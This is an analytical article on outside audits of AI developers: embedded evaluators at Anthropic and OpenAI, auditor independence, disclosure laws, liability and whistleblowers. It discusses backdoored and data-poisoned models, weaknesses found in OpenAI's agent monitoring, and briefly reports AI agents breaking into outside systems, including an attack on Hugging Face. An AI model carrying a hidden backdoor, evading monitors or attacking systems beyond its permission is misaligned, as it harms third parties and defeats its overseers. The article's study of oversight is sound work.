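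OpenAI argues that the most useful audit reports specify which claim the evaluation addresses. In a backdoor audit, for example, an auditor can support the claim "we searched these checkpoints for two weeks with these tools", but not the claim "this model has no backdoor".

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor, and decides whether to hire it again, has considerable influence over the result, even if nobody asks for a favourable report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture have had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

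An auditor that refuses the developer's money may still not be fully independent of the developer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

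Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The main weakness in that comparison is Gyges's last point, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiner. A regulator could fix this for AI by charging every developer a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Gyges's case against METR's independence seems overstated in one respect, since METR later publicly disputed Anthropic's view of Anthropic's own threshold.

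### From the September pledges to the November contracts

The current arrangements began after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators' work would include assessing training pipelines as well as finished models. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

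Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute the redactions. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

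METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Withholding the architecture is understandable commercially, but it would hinder a search for backdoors, since a developer can hide one there.

OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, try a more limited arrangement in July and August. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that stayed in the building. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a summary. The reviewers had no right to say what OpenAI had removed.

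On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can get model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will put a team of six inside the company for four months.

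That is much more than outsiders usually see, but several researchers consider it well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

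Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another of Apollo's terms, which bars Apollo from publishing something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but some findings still depend on the developer's word.

Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model with a backdoor that the developer ordered could pass, because the backdoor carries out those intentions. The assessors might still find the backdoor because they can look at relevant training data, but nobody has asked them to confirm that this is all the data OpenAI used.

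### What the law makes developers state

A law can make developers disclose information, submit to audits, or face penalties for false statements. Most current laws require disclosure, few require audits, and the penalties vary greatly.

| Law | Duty to disclose | Duty to undergo audits | Penalty for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A public summary of the training content, and technical documents when the Commission asks | No regular audit, but the Commission can evaluate a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
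| California AB 2013 | A summary of the training datasets on the developer's website | None | None in the act itself |
| California SB 53 | A safety framework, and reports on new frontier models | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework, and reports of serious incidents | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |

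The EU's summary follows a template that includes, among other things, the top 10% of scraped web domains by volume of content. That list would help a publisher whose large website is in the data, but it would not reveal 250 poisoned documents on an obscure site. Under the act's recitals, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, should check that developers have met this duty without assessing the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

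The Commission has had stronger powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and obtain access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can use these powers to test a developer's statement, but it first needs some reason to doubt the statement. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

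California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to give a high-level description of their training datasets, including the sources, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it used synthetic data. The act creates no inspector and sets no penalty, so anyone challenging a false entry would have to use other laws, such as the state's unfair competition law.

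Disclosures like these can be true but too vague to check. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on openness, gave OpenAI zero for its account of how it acquired training data for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had written that the data included public internet content, material from partners, and information from users and its own trainers. It is hard to imagine evidence that would prove this false. Penalties for false statements can encourage such vagueness, since the safest statement is one that nobody can test. A law that required a hash of the dataset and a count of its documents would give auditors specific claims to check.

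SB 53, California's law on frontier models, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, including changes by insiders, so a developer that lied about those controls could face a penalty. The prohibition may not cover a false list of datasets.

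Illinois SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. A yearly audit can test whether two-person approval and logging worked in practice, if the developer has kept the records, but it may come too late for a model that users adopted eleven months earlier. California also passed a law on AI auditors in 2026. Rules for auditors make their reports more reliable, but they cannot make up for a developer's refusal to give access.

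The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord sets no penalty for false statements or broken promises. Under general US consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission could still pursue a company that deceived its customers about its audits.

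### Liability, and what it fails to deter

Some people would rather punish lies after the fact than inspect everything in advance. This lets the developer, which knows its own records better than any inspector, choose the cheapest way to keep its statements true. It also means a regulator doesn't have to understand each new training method. Liability becomes more serious as developers sell shares to the public, because investors can sue over materially false statements in a listing prospectus.

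The objection is that penalties deter only developers who expect to be caught. Suppose that lying about its training data saves a developer $50 million. A maximum fine of $1 million would not deter it even if discovery were certain. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could face an EU fine of $600 million, but that outweighs the gain only if the chance of paying it exceeds about one in twelve. Audits often miss well-concealed behaviour, and even if one found a backdoor, investigators would still have to prove that the developer had planted it.

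Some offenders also do not base their decisions on money. An engineer working for a foreign intelligence service does not care whether the developer pays a fine, though they may fear prison. An executive who wants a model secretly loyal to them may expect to gain more than any court could take away.

Liability works better for incidents that have come to light than for a backdoor that nobody has triggered, which leaves no victim to complain. ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and cited 80 incidents that he says showed a "loss of control". The suit followed incidents that were already known, including one with an outside victim.

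Whistleblowers can make a falsehood more likely to be discovered when many people know about it. If ten employees know that the company hid a training run, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. With two employees, it is 19%. The real figures depend on whether employees feel safe reporting and whether they influence each other, but the comparison suggests that whistleblowing is better at exposing a large undeclared run than at exposing the insertion of 250 poisoned documents, which fewer people may know about. If an employee also provides the hash of the real dataset, investigators can compare it with the published commitment.

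SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who only prepares training data might not qualify for this protection and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The EU's AI Act extends the existing whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act.

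These protections matter only if employees believe in them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes their account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. But Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will hear less from the people most likely to know what went into a model.
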